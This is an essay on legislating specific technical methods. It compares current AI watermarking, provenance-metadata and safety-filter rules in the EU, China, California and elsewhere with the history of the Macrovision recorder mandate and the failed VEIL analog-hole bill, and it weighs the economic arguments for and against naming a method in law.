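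Interoperability rules may push companies toward similar watermarks. A person who wants to check a picture today may have to try each developer's detector in turn. IPTC reports that the code's signatories have until February 2, 2027 to fix this, and that they can do so in two ways. They can use a public industry standard that routes a query to the right detector, or they can put a readable signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. Either approach would standardize how people find the right detector and leave each company free to change its watermark. The guidelines go further by letting a provider use its own watermark detector only until a standard detector that works for every provider's content is available. If that detector recognized only a few kinds of watermark, a developer would have to get a new kind added before switching to it.

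The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these rules, will review the code at least every two years. Under the paragraph of Article 50 on codes, as rewritten by the Omnibus, the Commission may adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider, including those that never signed the code. The Commission has found the current code adequate, so it has no reason to adopt such rules now. But they could move Europe from requiring a result to requiring a named method without a new vote in the European Parliament.

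### China specifies the field

China's rules began as a fairly general duty and became exact in two further steps. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on September 1. AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels hidden in the file. AI services must put an implicit label in the metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They are "encouraged", but not required, to add digital watermarks.

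Article 11 of the measures also requires services to follow mandatory national standards, much as the American headlamp rule incorporated outside specifications. The relevant standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full and observes that such standards can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the legal provisions do.

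The standard requires a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. Its value must be a text string with seven entries in a set format. One entry, called Label, is 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be and 3 if someone suspects it is. Others identify the service that made the content and the platform that distributed it, and give each one's reference number. Two reserved entries can hold security information, such as an optional digital signature. The standard permits watermarks but does not require them.

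The rules for visible and audible labels are almost as specific. The height of text on a picture must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shortest side, and text on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of one short, one long and two short sounds, which is Morse code for "AI".

A separate guide specifies where the field goes in an image file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content* reports that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the guide on August 28, 2025, four days before the rules took effect. The guide covers common formats such as JPEG and PNG and prescribes the committee's own namespace, a label that identifies whose definition of a field software should apply.

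Platforms must read the metadata field. If the metadata shows that content is AI-made, the platform must display a notice beside it. If there is no such metadata but the user says the content is synthetic, the notice must say that it may be synthetic. If there is neither metadata nor a user declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These three cases correspond to the values 1, 2 and 3 in the Label entry. The platform also adds its own details to the metadata. Platforms could not reliably read the metadata if every AI service invented its own field, which is probably why the standard is so detailed.

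China could have built on an existing metadata field. According to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, Meta, Apple, Google and others already identify AI-made images with a property called Digital Source Type. A developer that serves China and other markets can include both labels, since the Chinese standard limits a file to one copy of its own label and does not appear to restrict other metadata. Including both has little downside because a few extra lines of text do not change the image.

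No single company owns the required field, unlike Macrovision's signal. But parts of the standard may involve patents, according to its foreword, which disclaims responsibility for identifying them.

### California follows the industry

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applies to developers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These developers must offer a free tool that detects content from their own systems, and must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems make. An amending law, AB 853, moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and extended the act to other companies (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025).

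The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent that this is technically feasible. The legislature named no technique, but this requirement favors watermarks over ordinary metadata. Metadata is easy to remove, so a developer that relied on it alone would have to argue that nothing sturdier was feasible. A watermark can hold only a small amount of information, however, and the disclosure has to convey several facts. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the law, these include the system that made the content, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Under the same analysis, the developer may supply them through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark would need to carry only enough information to find the right page.

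From January 2027 the act also applies to large online platforms, which include social networks, file-sharing services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must look for provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the data. From January 2028 makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default embed a hidden record of the device and the time, again following widely adopted specifications. This record will mark genuine recordings, so people won't have to rely only on the absence of an AI label.

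This phrase is the closest these laws come to requiring a technology from an approved list, but no such list exists. The act does not identify the qualifying specifications or define "widely," and it assigns no agency to decide. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that wants to avoid a dispute will support the specification that most clearly qualifies, which is currently probably C2PA.

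The phrase has no fixed date, so a successor could qualify without an amendment. But platforms don't have to read a successor until it is widely adopted, and developers have little reason to adopt a mark that platforms don't read. A lead reinforces itself in a similar way in Arthur's model of competing technologies, and here the law adds to the leader's advantage. But a platform may read a new mark voluntarily, and a company such as Google or Meta, which runs both AI systems and large platforms, could add a new mark to its AI output and read it on its platforms. And once a second specification qualifies, platforms must look for both.

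AB 853 also applies to models that people download and run themselves. From January 2027, a website that hosts AI models or their source code may not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required disclosures.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that output came from generative AI and leaves the technique largely to them. India's rules for online services, as amended in February 2026, require services that let people create synthetic media to label it prominently and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata or record its origin in another suitable way. The metadata requirement is looser than an equivalence clause because a service does not have to show that its alternative works as well. The Indian government had proposed that the label cover at least 10 percent of a picture, but it dropped that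 figure from the final rules.

### Filters without a named classifier

Laws on dangerous output are further from the DMCA's approach. California's SB 243, which the governor signed on the same day as AB 853, is meant to protect children from harmful effects of companion chatbots, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). The statute bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services, so the operator has to recognize when a user is at risk. A safety classifier could do that, as could a chatbot trained to do it or a cruder list of phrases.

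The EU came closer to requiring filters in the Digital Omnibus. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for that purpose. It also does so if the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such output without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

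The preamble to the European Union's amendments lists measures that could qualify, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts as they arrive, and "content classification and filtering mechanisms". Classifiers are one option in this open list. To count as adequate, the measures must both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore can't defend a filter that fails by saying that its competitors use the same one.

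Leaving the list open is practical because the measures that work depend on how a model is released. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can check every prompt and picture. If it publishes the model for others to download, users can leave out any separate classifier, so measures built into the model, such as cleaner training data, matter more. A statute that required one classifier would suit hosted models but do little for downloadable ones. The preamble therefore tells regulators to consider the system's release and distribution strategy when they judge corrective measures.

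China again goes into more detail, though in a technical document rather than a statute. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI services, which call for keyword lists of at least 10,000 entries and classification models that cover 31 listed risks. Companies still choose which classifier to use.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it requires | Who chooses the technique | Do alternatives count? | How it can change | Status in December 2026 |
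|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks and working detection | Provider | Yes, if they achieve the result | Tightens with the state of the art | Applies to new and existing systems |
| EU code of practice | Signed metadata and an invisible watermark | The code's drafters | Only as additions, or outside the code | AI Office review at least every two years | Voluntary; assessed as adequate |
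| China's measures and GB 45438-2025 | "AIGC" metadata field and perceptible labels | State standards bodies | Only as additions | A revised standard | In force since September 2025 |
| California, AI developers | Hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, where feasible | Developer | Yes | Amendment; feasibility also moves | Start date was August 2, 2026 |
| California, platforms and device makers | Reading or writing provenance data under widely adopted specifications | Standards bodies and the market | Once widely adopted | Follows industry adoption | Starts January 2027 (platforms) and January 2028 (devices) |
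| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Disclosure that output is AI-made | Mostly the company | Yes | Amendment or new decree | In force since January 2026 |
| India's amended rules | Label, plus metadata or another record of origin | Service | Yes | Government amends the rules | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Adequate safeguards against certain sexual content | Provider | Yes | Tightens with the state of the art | Amendments in force since July 2026 |
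| California SB 243 | A protocol against self-harm content | Operator | Yes | Amendment | In force since January 2026 |

### Compared with the recorder rule

Section 1201(k) bound the makers of the device that read the signal. Most AI marking rules instead bind the company that makes the content. Article 50(2) binds only that company, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve and identify marks. China and California bind platforms as well.

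How exact a law must be depends largely on whether it binds the companies that mark content or those whose machines must respond to the mark. A legislature can require an AI developer to mark its output without specifying the mark, because the developer can supply a detector that recognizes it. But a law that requires other companies' machines to respond to a mark has to indicate which one. Congress therefore had to identify a signal for recorders, and China had to identify a metadata field for platforms. A single California act includes both kinds of duty, describing a result for developers and referring to specifications for platforms. In Europe, the demand for interoperability creates some of the same pressure to be exact, even though platforms have no duty to read marks.

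This pressure is much weaker for filters. A classifier checks text or images inside one company's system, so no outside device has to understand how it works. The best practical reason for naming Macrovision's signal was the need for a common one, and that need does not apply to filters.

Like section 1201(k), the marking rules are all additive, so a developer could put C2PA metadata, the Chinese field and two watermarks in one picture without breaking any of them, provided the watermarks did not interfere with each other. The rules differ more in how they treat people who remove a mark. China forbids anyone to maliciously delete or alter the labels, or to provide tools for doing so. This is the closest counterpart to the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools. The European code calls for signatories to prohibit removal in their terms of use, and California forbids platforms from knowingly stripping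 the data.

The laws differ most in how their definitions can change. Congress fixed the definitions in section 1201(k) in 1998, and only Congress could change them. China's field is also fixed, down to a character set from 2022, but the standards authorities can revise it without new legislation. Europe's requirement changes with good practice, and in most cases the code will be the first evidence of what good practice is. The code's drafters or the AI Office can replace a technique at the next review, so recognition of a better one might take two years. California sets no timetable, and a better specification will count there only once enough companies have chosen it.

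## The case against writing a method into law

Critics of named-method requirements object most to definitions that only a legislature can change, because they expect engineers to find better methods and doubt that lawmakers will respond in time. Leahy made the same point in 1998 while defending the recorder rule. Others in Congress were blunter when the film studios asked for a second rule in 2005. At a hearing that year, Representative Zoe Lofgren, who came from Silicon Valley, said of mandating particular technologies that "we should never vote to do that" (House Judiciary Committee, *Content Protection in the Digital Age*, 2006). She wanted private bodies to set several standards and the market to choose among them.

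Gary Shapiro, who ran the Consumer Electronics Association, thought that leaving the choice to a regulator was not much better. In *Testimony of Mr. Gary Shapiro* (2006), he argued that a very specific mandate could "constrain technology, competition, and consumers for decades", while a vague one would only hand an agency the decisions that industry had failed to make in ten years of talks. His objection to handing over those decisions also applies to approved-list requirements. He proposed putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the mandate, and doing nothing until they meet it.

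### Why users stay with a worse method

The economic part of the argument explains how a bad choice could last. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the best-known example, the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the layout most offices owned, and offices bought the layout most typists knew, so nobody had much reason to change alone. David believed this was why a faster layout, which August Dvorak patented in 1936, failed to replace QWERTY.

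In Arthur's model of competing technologies, people arrive one at a time and choose once. For a law that already requires something, it is more useful to ask whether existing users will leave. Suppose method A has quality 5 and method B has quality 8. Each user also gains 6 times the share of all users who have the same method, perhaps because more platforms can read a common mark. If *b* is the share using B, the payoffs are:

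- A: 5 + 6(1 − *b*) = 11 − 6*b*
- B: 8 + 6*b*

When everyone uses A, each user gets 11. The first person to switch to B gets only 8, although everyone would get 14 if they all switched. If *b* is the share of users on B, an individual does better with B when 8 + 6*b* exceeds 11 − 6*b*, which happens once *b* passes 25 percent.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 4 on anyone who drops A. The gain from switching to B must then outweigh the penalty too, so B spreads without help only once its share passes 7/12, or about 58 percent.

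| Share using B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Payoff from B with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 58% | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 14 | 10 |

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that a market would stay at 11 for long when 14 is available. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard and found it weak. The US Navy trial had poor controls, and Dvorak himself was probably involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who got more practice. So QWERTY may not show a market stuck with the wrong product, although it is the standard example.

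Their theoretical reply, that B's owner can pay people to switch, also works well in the example. The first user to switch needs a payment of 3, and the amount needed falls steadily to zero as B's share rises to 25 percent. If one payment settles each user's choice, the payments average 0.375 per user across the whole market. Switching everyone is worth 3 per user, so B's owner could fund the payments with an eighth of the gain.

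The penalty also raises the threshold, but it ruins this plan mainly by leaving users worse off even if they all switch to B. If they still faced the penalty, they would get 10, which is less than the 11 they started with, so B's owner could never recover the subsidy from them. Any penalty above 3 has this effect, because the better method adds only 3. B's owner would therefore have to persuade the legislature instead of the users.

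The danger is smaller if the law is additive and the methods don't interfere, because a developer can then use both. It gets B's quality and still reaches everyone who reads A, for a payoff of 14 minus the cost of running the second method. That is more than 11 whenever the extra cost is below 3, even if nobody else has B.

The other variation removes the benefit of sharing a method. B is then worth 8 and A is worth 5, so every company switches at once. But if the law fines companies 4 for dropping A, B is worth only 4 and none of them switch. A safety classifier is close to this case, because a company gains little from its competitors' using the same one. Companies would therefore face little market lock-in of this kind, but a law could still keep them from replacing the classifier.

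### The analog hole bill

By the early 2000s, films were reaching American homes in protected digital form, but most televisions were still analog. A cable box had to remove the protection and convert the picture to analog before sending it to the television. Anyone could connect a converter to the box's analog output and make an unprotected digital file. The studios called this the analog hole. Stereophile's *Closing the Analog Hole* explained that systems like Macrovision could protect standard-definition signals, but nothing similar existed for high definition.

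In December 2005 F. James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* (2005) would have required consumer devices that convert analog video to digital form to detect and obey two signals. One was CGMS-A, a set of copying instructions that many recorders already read. The other was VEIL (Video Encoded Invisible Light), a watermark in the picture that a company in St. Louis sold.

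VEIL was there because people could easily strip out CGMS-A. A device that found neither signal would allow copying. If it found the VEIL watermark but no CGMS-A copying instructions, it would treat them as removed and let the viewer watch the program but keep a recording for no more than 90 minutes. Shapiro pointed out that this default would forbid copying even where the program's owner had not intended to forbid it or had no right to.

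Manufacturers who broke the rule would owe damages of $200 to $2,500 per device. Anyone who did so willfully for profit could go to prison for up to five years on a first offense.

The bill gave the Patent and Trademark Office more power to make changes than any agency had under the 1998 recorder rule. The office would keep lists of acceptable digital outputs and recording methods, and could add to them. For the watermark, however, the bill allowed improvements only if VEIL had become "materially ineffective", and only as upgrades to "the same underlying VEIL technology". A rival watermark could not qualify, even if it worked better. Lofgren noticed the restriction in an earlier draft and asked how innovation could happen under it. An update clause that permits only newer versions of the same product can therefore entrench a supplier almost as firmly as having no update clause.

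### A secret specification

The opponents' best evidence was how hard it was to find out what the bill would require. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, asked the company for the VEIL specification. He recounted in CITP Blog's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006) that the company would provide it for $10,000 and a promise not to discuss it with anyone. Even then, the buyer would learn only how to detect the mark, not how the company put it into the video.

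The technology's secrecy made the bill's update clause unworkable. The clause required the Patent and Trademark Office to run an "open and public" negotiation about improvements. Felten observed in CITP Blog's *Analog Hole Bill Requires "Open and Public" Discussion of Secret Technology* that people who have sworn not to describe a technology can't negotiate in public about repairing it. A petitioner would also have to show that adjusting the embedding process could not solve the problem, but no outsider knew how that process worked.

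The company did release a summary of its tests, which Felten went through in CITP Blog's *What's in the Secret VEIL Test Results?*. The testers had altered the video in ten ways that the summary did not identify. Depending on the alteration, the mark became undetectable in anywhere from 0 to 58 percent of cases. Viewers reported a visible difference 29 percent of the time. A reader replied that those viewers had picked out the marked clip slightly less than half the time, no better than guessing, which weakens the second result considerably. The first is more damaging, since nobody outside could tell whether the alteration that defeated the mark was something exotic or an ordinary step in compressing a video. (Shapiro told senators that the mark failed 42 percent of the time. That doesn't match the summary, though 42 percent is the share that would survive the worst alteration.)

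VEIL also had almost no record of use in copy protection. Gigi Sohn, who led the consumer group Public Knowledge, testified that it had previously been used only to make toys interact with Batman cartoons, and that a cross-industry discussion group had quickly dismissed the pairing of the two signals (Sohn, 2006, *Testimony of Gigi B. Sohn*). Dan Glickman, head of the studios' trade association, instead told the House Judiciary Committee that years of technical meetings had produced a broad consensus, and he had letters of support from IBM and the electronics firm Thomson. But Michael Petricone, also of the Consumer Electronics Association, said that the industry did not know who held the patents on VEIL or what a license would cost. It is hard to see how manufacturers could have agreed to the technology without knowing either.

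### Design freedom, and why the bill failed

Petricone called the draft a "massive Government design mandate" that would extend to cars, aircraft and medical devices. Representative Rick Boucher worried that it would reach every personal computer. Chris Cookson of Warner Brothers said, at a June 2006 hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Analog Hole* (2006), that the studios wanted to regulate only consumer products for digitizing video. The bill's text partly supported him, since it exempted professional devices and covered only equipment designed for certain video signals. But it left the Patent and Trademark Office to decide which signals those were, so a manufacturer reading it in 2006 could not be sure what it covered.

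Matthew Zinn, the general counsel of TiVo, which made digital video recorders, warned that the company could face a ruinous lawsuit if someone else owned a patent on the required technology. The maker of the BlackBerry had just paid $612 million to settle a patent case. A company that must use a named method can't investigate the patents and design around them, as it could if it chose its own method. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the hearing, suggested giving manufacturers immunity for doing what the government had ordered, which would protect TiVo but harm the patent's owner.

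The bill never came to a vote. The last step recorded in Legilist's *Copying processes* is a referral to a subcommittee in February 2006. Congress did not explain why the bill stalled, but the hearings suggest two reasons.

The studios could not say how much the analog hole cost them. Glickman estimated that copying for family and friends cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year and believed the hole accounted for "a big part" of it. Specter asked to see the method behind the figure. Even Hatch, who had guided the recorder rule through Congress in 1998, doubted that the problem was as big as some thought.

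The industries also had not reached an agreement this time, whereas in 1998 they had brought Congress a finished one. Petricone first saw two of the House subcommittee's three bills three days before its hearing. Specter ended the Senate hearing by telling the two sides to negotiate, saying they would be happier with their own solution than with one from Congress.

The bill's failure only partly supports the view that legislatures should not name methods. It shows that lawmakers can be wary of an untested method, but a bill naming an open, well-tested watermark with a settled license might have passed. Later changes in equipment are better evidence for the critics. Cookson himself described the analog hole as a transitional problem, and some later players dropped analog outputs, yet the law would have gone on requiring VEIL detectors for whatever analog inputs remained.

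### The same argument about AI

AI developers raised a related objection in 2024 to California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for amendments in a letter that July. It argued that enforcing detailed standards in advance might suit a mature industry, but that AI safety was a young field whose best practices were still being researched. It preferred that a company be held liable if a catastrophe happened, and that the quality of its safety plan be considered at that point.

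The letter's reasoning applies even more strongly to a law that names a method than to SB 1047, which named no watermark or classifier. If researchers don't yet know what a good safety plan contains, they know even less about which classifier will look best in five years.

After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and keep to them, but lets them choose the techniques. Companies naturally like rules that let them choose how to comply, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that this design is best for the public.

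Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues have less of a commercial stake, and they put the objection more carefully in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They accept that specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they worry that such rules become outdated quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes. They recommend starting with broad principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and building the regulator's expertise. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

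Unlike Lofgren's "never", the advice from Schuett and colleagues depends on conditions that can change, including that many safety practices are new and that developers are better placed than regulators to improve them. Once a practice has settled, or if developers stop improving it, the same reasoning supports a more specific rule. Their proposal also needs a regulator that can tell good safety measures from bad ones. In a state without one, broad principles may produce well-written documents but little else.

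### What the critics have to prove

The general case against naming a method in law depends on timing, because a better method has to arrive while the rule still matters. Leahy told the Senate Judiciary Committee that none of the expert witnesses would say what technology would look like in ten years. That is a good reason to expect change, but a weaker reason to expect a better way of doing the same job, and apparently none ever appeared for analog tape.

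The objection also holds only if the rule itself keeps the successor out. Whether it does depends on how the rule is drafted, as the VEIL-only upgrade clause shows, and on how quickly lawmakers correct mistakes. Rules for cars and power plants offer more evidence on the speed of correction than rules for video do.

Finally, the case against requiring a method now depends on waiting doing less harm than locking in an inferior method. Suppose a law requiring A would prevent 10 units of harm a year that companies would not otherwise prevent, while B will be ready in three years and would prevent 15. If the legislature waits and then requires B, it gives up 30 units of protection. If it requires A now, it gets those 30 units but loses 5 a year for as long as the law delays B. Requiring A is therefore the worse choice only if the law delays B by more than six years. The critics' case would be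 stronger if B were ready sooner or were much better than A, or if there were signs that companies would adopt A voluntarily.

In the copyright debate, opponents had good evidence that a mandate was largely unnecessary. Zinn said that nobody had demonstrated "a dime of lost revenue" from the analog hole. Sohn cited the DVD. Congress had declined to mandate protection for it, so the industry agreed on its own. Hackers broke that protection, but DVD sales still grew enormously. Most manufacturers also followed CGMS-A without a law, so the bill was needed mainly to bind the holdouts and impose the untested half of the system.

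This argument would be harder to make about a filter for nerve-agent requests. A studio that loses sales to copying can recover with next year's films, but a better classifier next year can't help people an attacker has already killed. If the available filter would stop even a few attacks that companies would otherwise let through, the harm from lock-in would have to be much larger to outweigh that benefit.

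## The case for writing a method into law

Some protections work only if nearly everyone uses the same one. A watermark detector, for example, recognizes only the marks it was designed to find. If twenty AI developers use twenty different watermarks, a social network has to run twenty detectors or leave some pictures unlabeled. Supporters of a named method think a legislature should choose one if companies can't agree.

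California has already run into this problem. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 did not hold developers to a shared standard for marks, but platforms had to read a mark only if it followed one. A developer could therefore comply with a mark that no platform had to read, and viewers would never learn that the picture was synthetic. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the act, explained this gap in the California Legislature's June 2026 analysis of SB 1000, a bill to amend the act. The June version of SB 1000 required provenance data to follow widely adopted specifications or be compatible with them. The bill became law on September 30, according to CalMatters.

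Companies sometimes settle on a common mark without a law because they all gain from having one, but each would prefer its own. Suppose two developers each earn 5 a year if they use the same mark and 2 if they don't, and the one whose mark they choose earns an extra 1. Either would earn more by accepting the other's mark than by using a different one. But each may hold out for 6, and every year they do so costs each of them at least 3. A legislature could end the delay by picking either mark, even at random.

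### The company that adopts a safeguard alone

Sometimes the difficulty is that nobody wants to go first. Take two companies that each earn 10. A safeguard costs its user 1, and a company that adopts it alone also loses 3 in sales to its rival, because customers prefer the product without it. One company's earnings then depend on both choices:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
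| Company adopts | 9 | 6 |
| Company does not adopt | 13 | 10 |

Each company earns more without the safeguard whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it. This is a bad outcome if adoption by both would spare the public 8 units of harm, because adoption would cost the two companies only 2 in total. A fine of more than 4 for leaving out the safeguard would make both adopt it.

This argument supports a law that binds every company, but the law need not name a method, because requiring a result would also stop companies from undercutting each other. Naming a method makes most sense where companies need a common signal and are also tempted to leave it out, as the makers of video recorders were. Safety classifiers don't need a common signal, so the case for naming a method is weaker for them.

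A named method is also easier to enforce. An inspector can play a protected tape and try to copy it, or open a picture file and look for China's required metadata field. Judging whether a watermark is as robust as is technically feasible takes experts, and the company's own experts will disagree with them. When the law names the method, a company also can't install something cheap and say that it did its best.

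A developer might still comply in name only, by installing the required classifier but setting its threshold so high that it blocked almost nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the threshold and probably the classifier version, and lawmakers would have to keep both up to date.

### The Macrovision rule as a precedent

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2002, the film studios asked Congress for help with digital television and the internet (*Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, 2006). Senator Ernest Hollings, the committee's chairman, argued that the dispute over copy protection was holding back broadband. About 80 percent of Americans could get broadband, but only 10 to 12 percent subscribed. He blamed this on a shortage of good films and programs online, which the studios were withholding for fear of theft.

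Hollings cited two precedents for a federal requirement. In 1962, with the government taking the lead, Congress required televisions to receive UHF channels as well as VHF ones. In 1998 it required video recorders to respond to Macrovision. Hollings said industry had agreed on that standard and Congress "validated the agreement".

The plan that Hollings and Senator Ted Stevens described went further than the 1998 precedent. The industries would get a deadline to agree on a standard, which the government would then enforce on all consumer devices, much as it had with Macrovision. If they failed to agree, government engineers would step in after consulting the private sector. There was no evidence in the history of the recorder rule that government engineers would choose well. Hollings also acknowledged that a single standard would eliminate existing proprietary systems, and said this was one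 reason some companies were slow to agree.

The studio witnesses worried about manufacturers that would not adopt the standard. Michael Eisner, who ran Disney, wanted it in every device that handled films, partly to stop those manufacturers from competing unfairly. Peter Chernin of News Corporation preferred a voluntary agreement, followed by a law to bind "rogue companies" that would not sign. His immediate concern was the broadcast flag, a marker in digital television signals that would instruct receivers not to let the program onto the internet. Talks with the companies that controlled the relevant licence had reached an impasse.

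Eisner cited Macrovision to show that Congress could mandate a technology, but he asked for standards that were open and could be upgraded without slow official procedures. The signal in the recorder rule was one company's property and could not be upgraded without them.

Senator John McCain was "apprehensive of proposals that select technological winners and losers". Senator George Allen doubted that a government mandate would withstand hackers, but could accept a law that ratified a standard all the parties had already agreed on. Some sceptics would therefore accept the 1998 model, and the main dispute was over what to do when talks failed. Hollings introduced a bill the next month, but it never came to a vote.

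Macrovision (2003) sided with Hollings the following February, in a submission to the Copyright Office signed by its president, William Krepick. The company thought the market usually chose well between protection products, but it made an exception for video watermarks because a recorder would need a separate detector for each kind and manufacturers would have to pay for them all. It therefore argued that a group of companies should be free to offer a single watermark on fair terms, and that the government should be ready to "select certain technology solutions" if industry could not agree in time. Krepick thought it was already time for the government to do this for the broadcast flag and for a watermark to close the analog hole.

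The point about multiple detectors is sound, and it also applies to AI watermarks today. Krepick put the cost of protection technology at 25 to 50 cents per device, which would come to between $2.5 million and $5 million on ten million recorders. But Macrovision was not a neutral adviser, because it belonged to a group of seven companies, including Sony and Philips, that was selling a video watermark. It admitted that hardware makers had not yet accepted the technology. A company that asks the government to choose a technology may also have to install a rival's product. When two congressmen proposed a compulsory watermark in 2005, they chose VEIL, from a company outside the group.

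### What happened when Congress named nothing

In the same 1998 act, Congress also tried the opposite approach and named no technique. Section 512 protects online services from damages for their users' copyright infringement if the services meet certain conditions. One condition, in section 512(i), is that they accommodate and do not interfere with "standard technical measures", which are techniques that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A technique qualifies only if a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers developed it in an open, voluntary process across several industries. It must also be available to everyone on reasonable terms and not impose substantial costs on the services. Congress urged the industries to start talks quickly.

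No technique has ever qualified. The U.S. Copyright Office found none in its 2020 report, after five years of study. Two senators asked it to look again, and its second inquiry drew 57 comments. Most commenters who addressed the question said that existing tools did not meet the definition, though a few companies and trade groups thought some did, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2022).

Copyright owners blamed the lack of standards on the services' incentives. Each standard would give a service another condition to meet before it could claim protection, so services were better off with none. The services could also block any standard, because the definition requires their agreement. The services answered that the internet had become too varied for a common measure and that voluntary tools worked better. Both explanations are plausible, and the copyright owners' explanation would hold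 even if the services were right about the internet.

The wording made agreement harder. Congress did not define "broad consensus", and the requirement that a measure be "developed" by consensus seemed to exclude a tool that one company had invented and everyone later adopted. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a measure qualified, either. The 2020 report noted that web crawlers, programs that search sites automatically, were already widely used, and that it was unclear what kept them from qualifying except the lack of a forum for voting on them. In 2022 the Copyright Office recommended clearer wording but declined to designate measures itself, saying it lacked the staff and expertise.

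The congressional committees had pointed to DVD copy protection as an example of the cooperation they wanted. The Copyright Office, citing the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, noted that the film industry owned major patents on DVD players, which forced the other companies to negotiate. Encryption gave the studios a further advantage. The US patent office's *Technological Protection Systems for Digitized Copyrighted Works* explains that only players licensed by a private industry body could decrypt a film, and that the licence required them to protect against copying. A manufacturer that refused the terms could not lawfully sell a player that worked with the studios' encrypted discs, whereas a website needed no such licence to host its users' videos.

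### Whether naming made the difference

Congress named a copy-protection signal for video recorders, and a common standard followed. No common standard emerged for online services, where Congress left the technology unnamed. But the two provisions differ in several other ways, so naming the technology may not explain the different outcomes.

| | Section 1201(k) | Section 512(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A duty | A condition of an optional protection |
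| Industry agreement | Came before the law | Congress hoped it would follow |
| Who is covered | Makers of one kind of machine | Online services of every kind |
| What they got for agreeing | Free licences and limits on use of the signal | Another condition to meet |

The timing of the agreement probably matters most. Congress could name Macrovision because the industries had already made their bargain, so naming it in the law was partly a result of the agreement it is supposed to have produced. If Congress had named a filter for online services in 1998 without such a bargain, it might have faced a long fight and ended up with a filter that few services could use.

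Copyright owners had some tools even without a standard. The 2020 report lists Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch and Vimeo among the services that use audio fingerprinting to spot known recordings. But no tool was open to all copyright owners. Many commenters told the Copyright Office that platforms made deals with large rights holders and shut out individual creators. Separate private tools can protect a record company that has the staff to deal with each platform, but they would be less useful to someone trying to find out which of twenty developers' systems had made a picture.

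Section 512(i) has lost force since then. In March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that merely knowing about customers' infringement no longer makes a provider liable for contributing to it. Two justices warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions in section 512. Any standard adopted today would therefore put less pressure on them than it would have before the ruling.

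The record of section 512(i) is good evidence against letting companies avoid a duty by refusing to agree on a standard, but weaker evidence against result-based requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to mark its output even without an agreed method, so it can't avoid the duty by blocking a standard.

### Who makes the case now

China has gone furthest in acting on the coordination argument. It requires every AI service to write the same metadata field and every platform to read it. Americans who also want coordination usually ask for a common standard without naming one in the statute.

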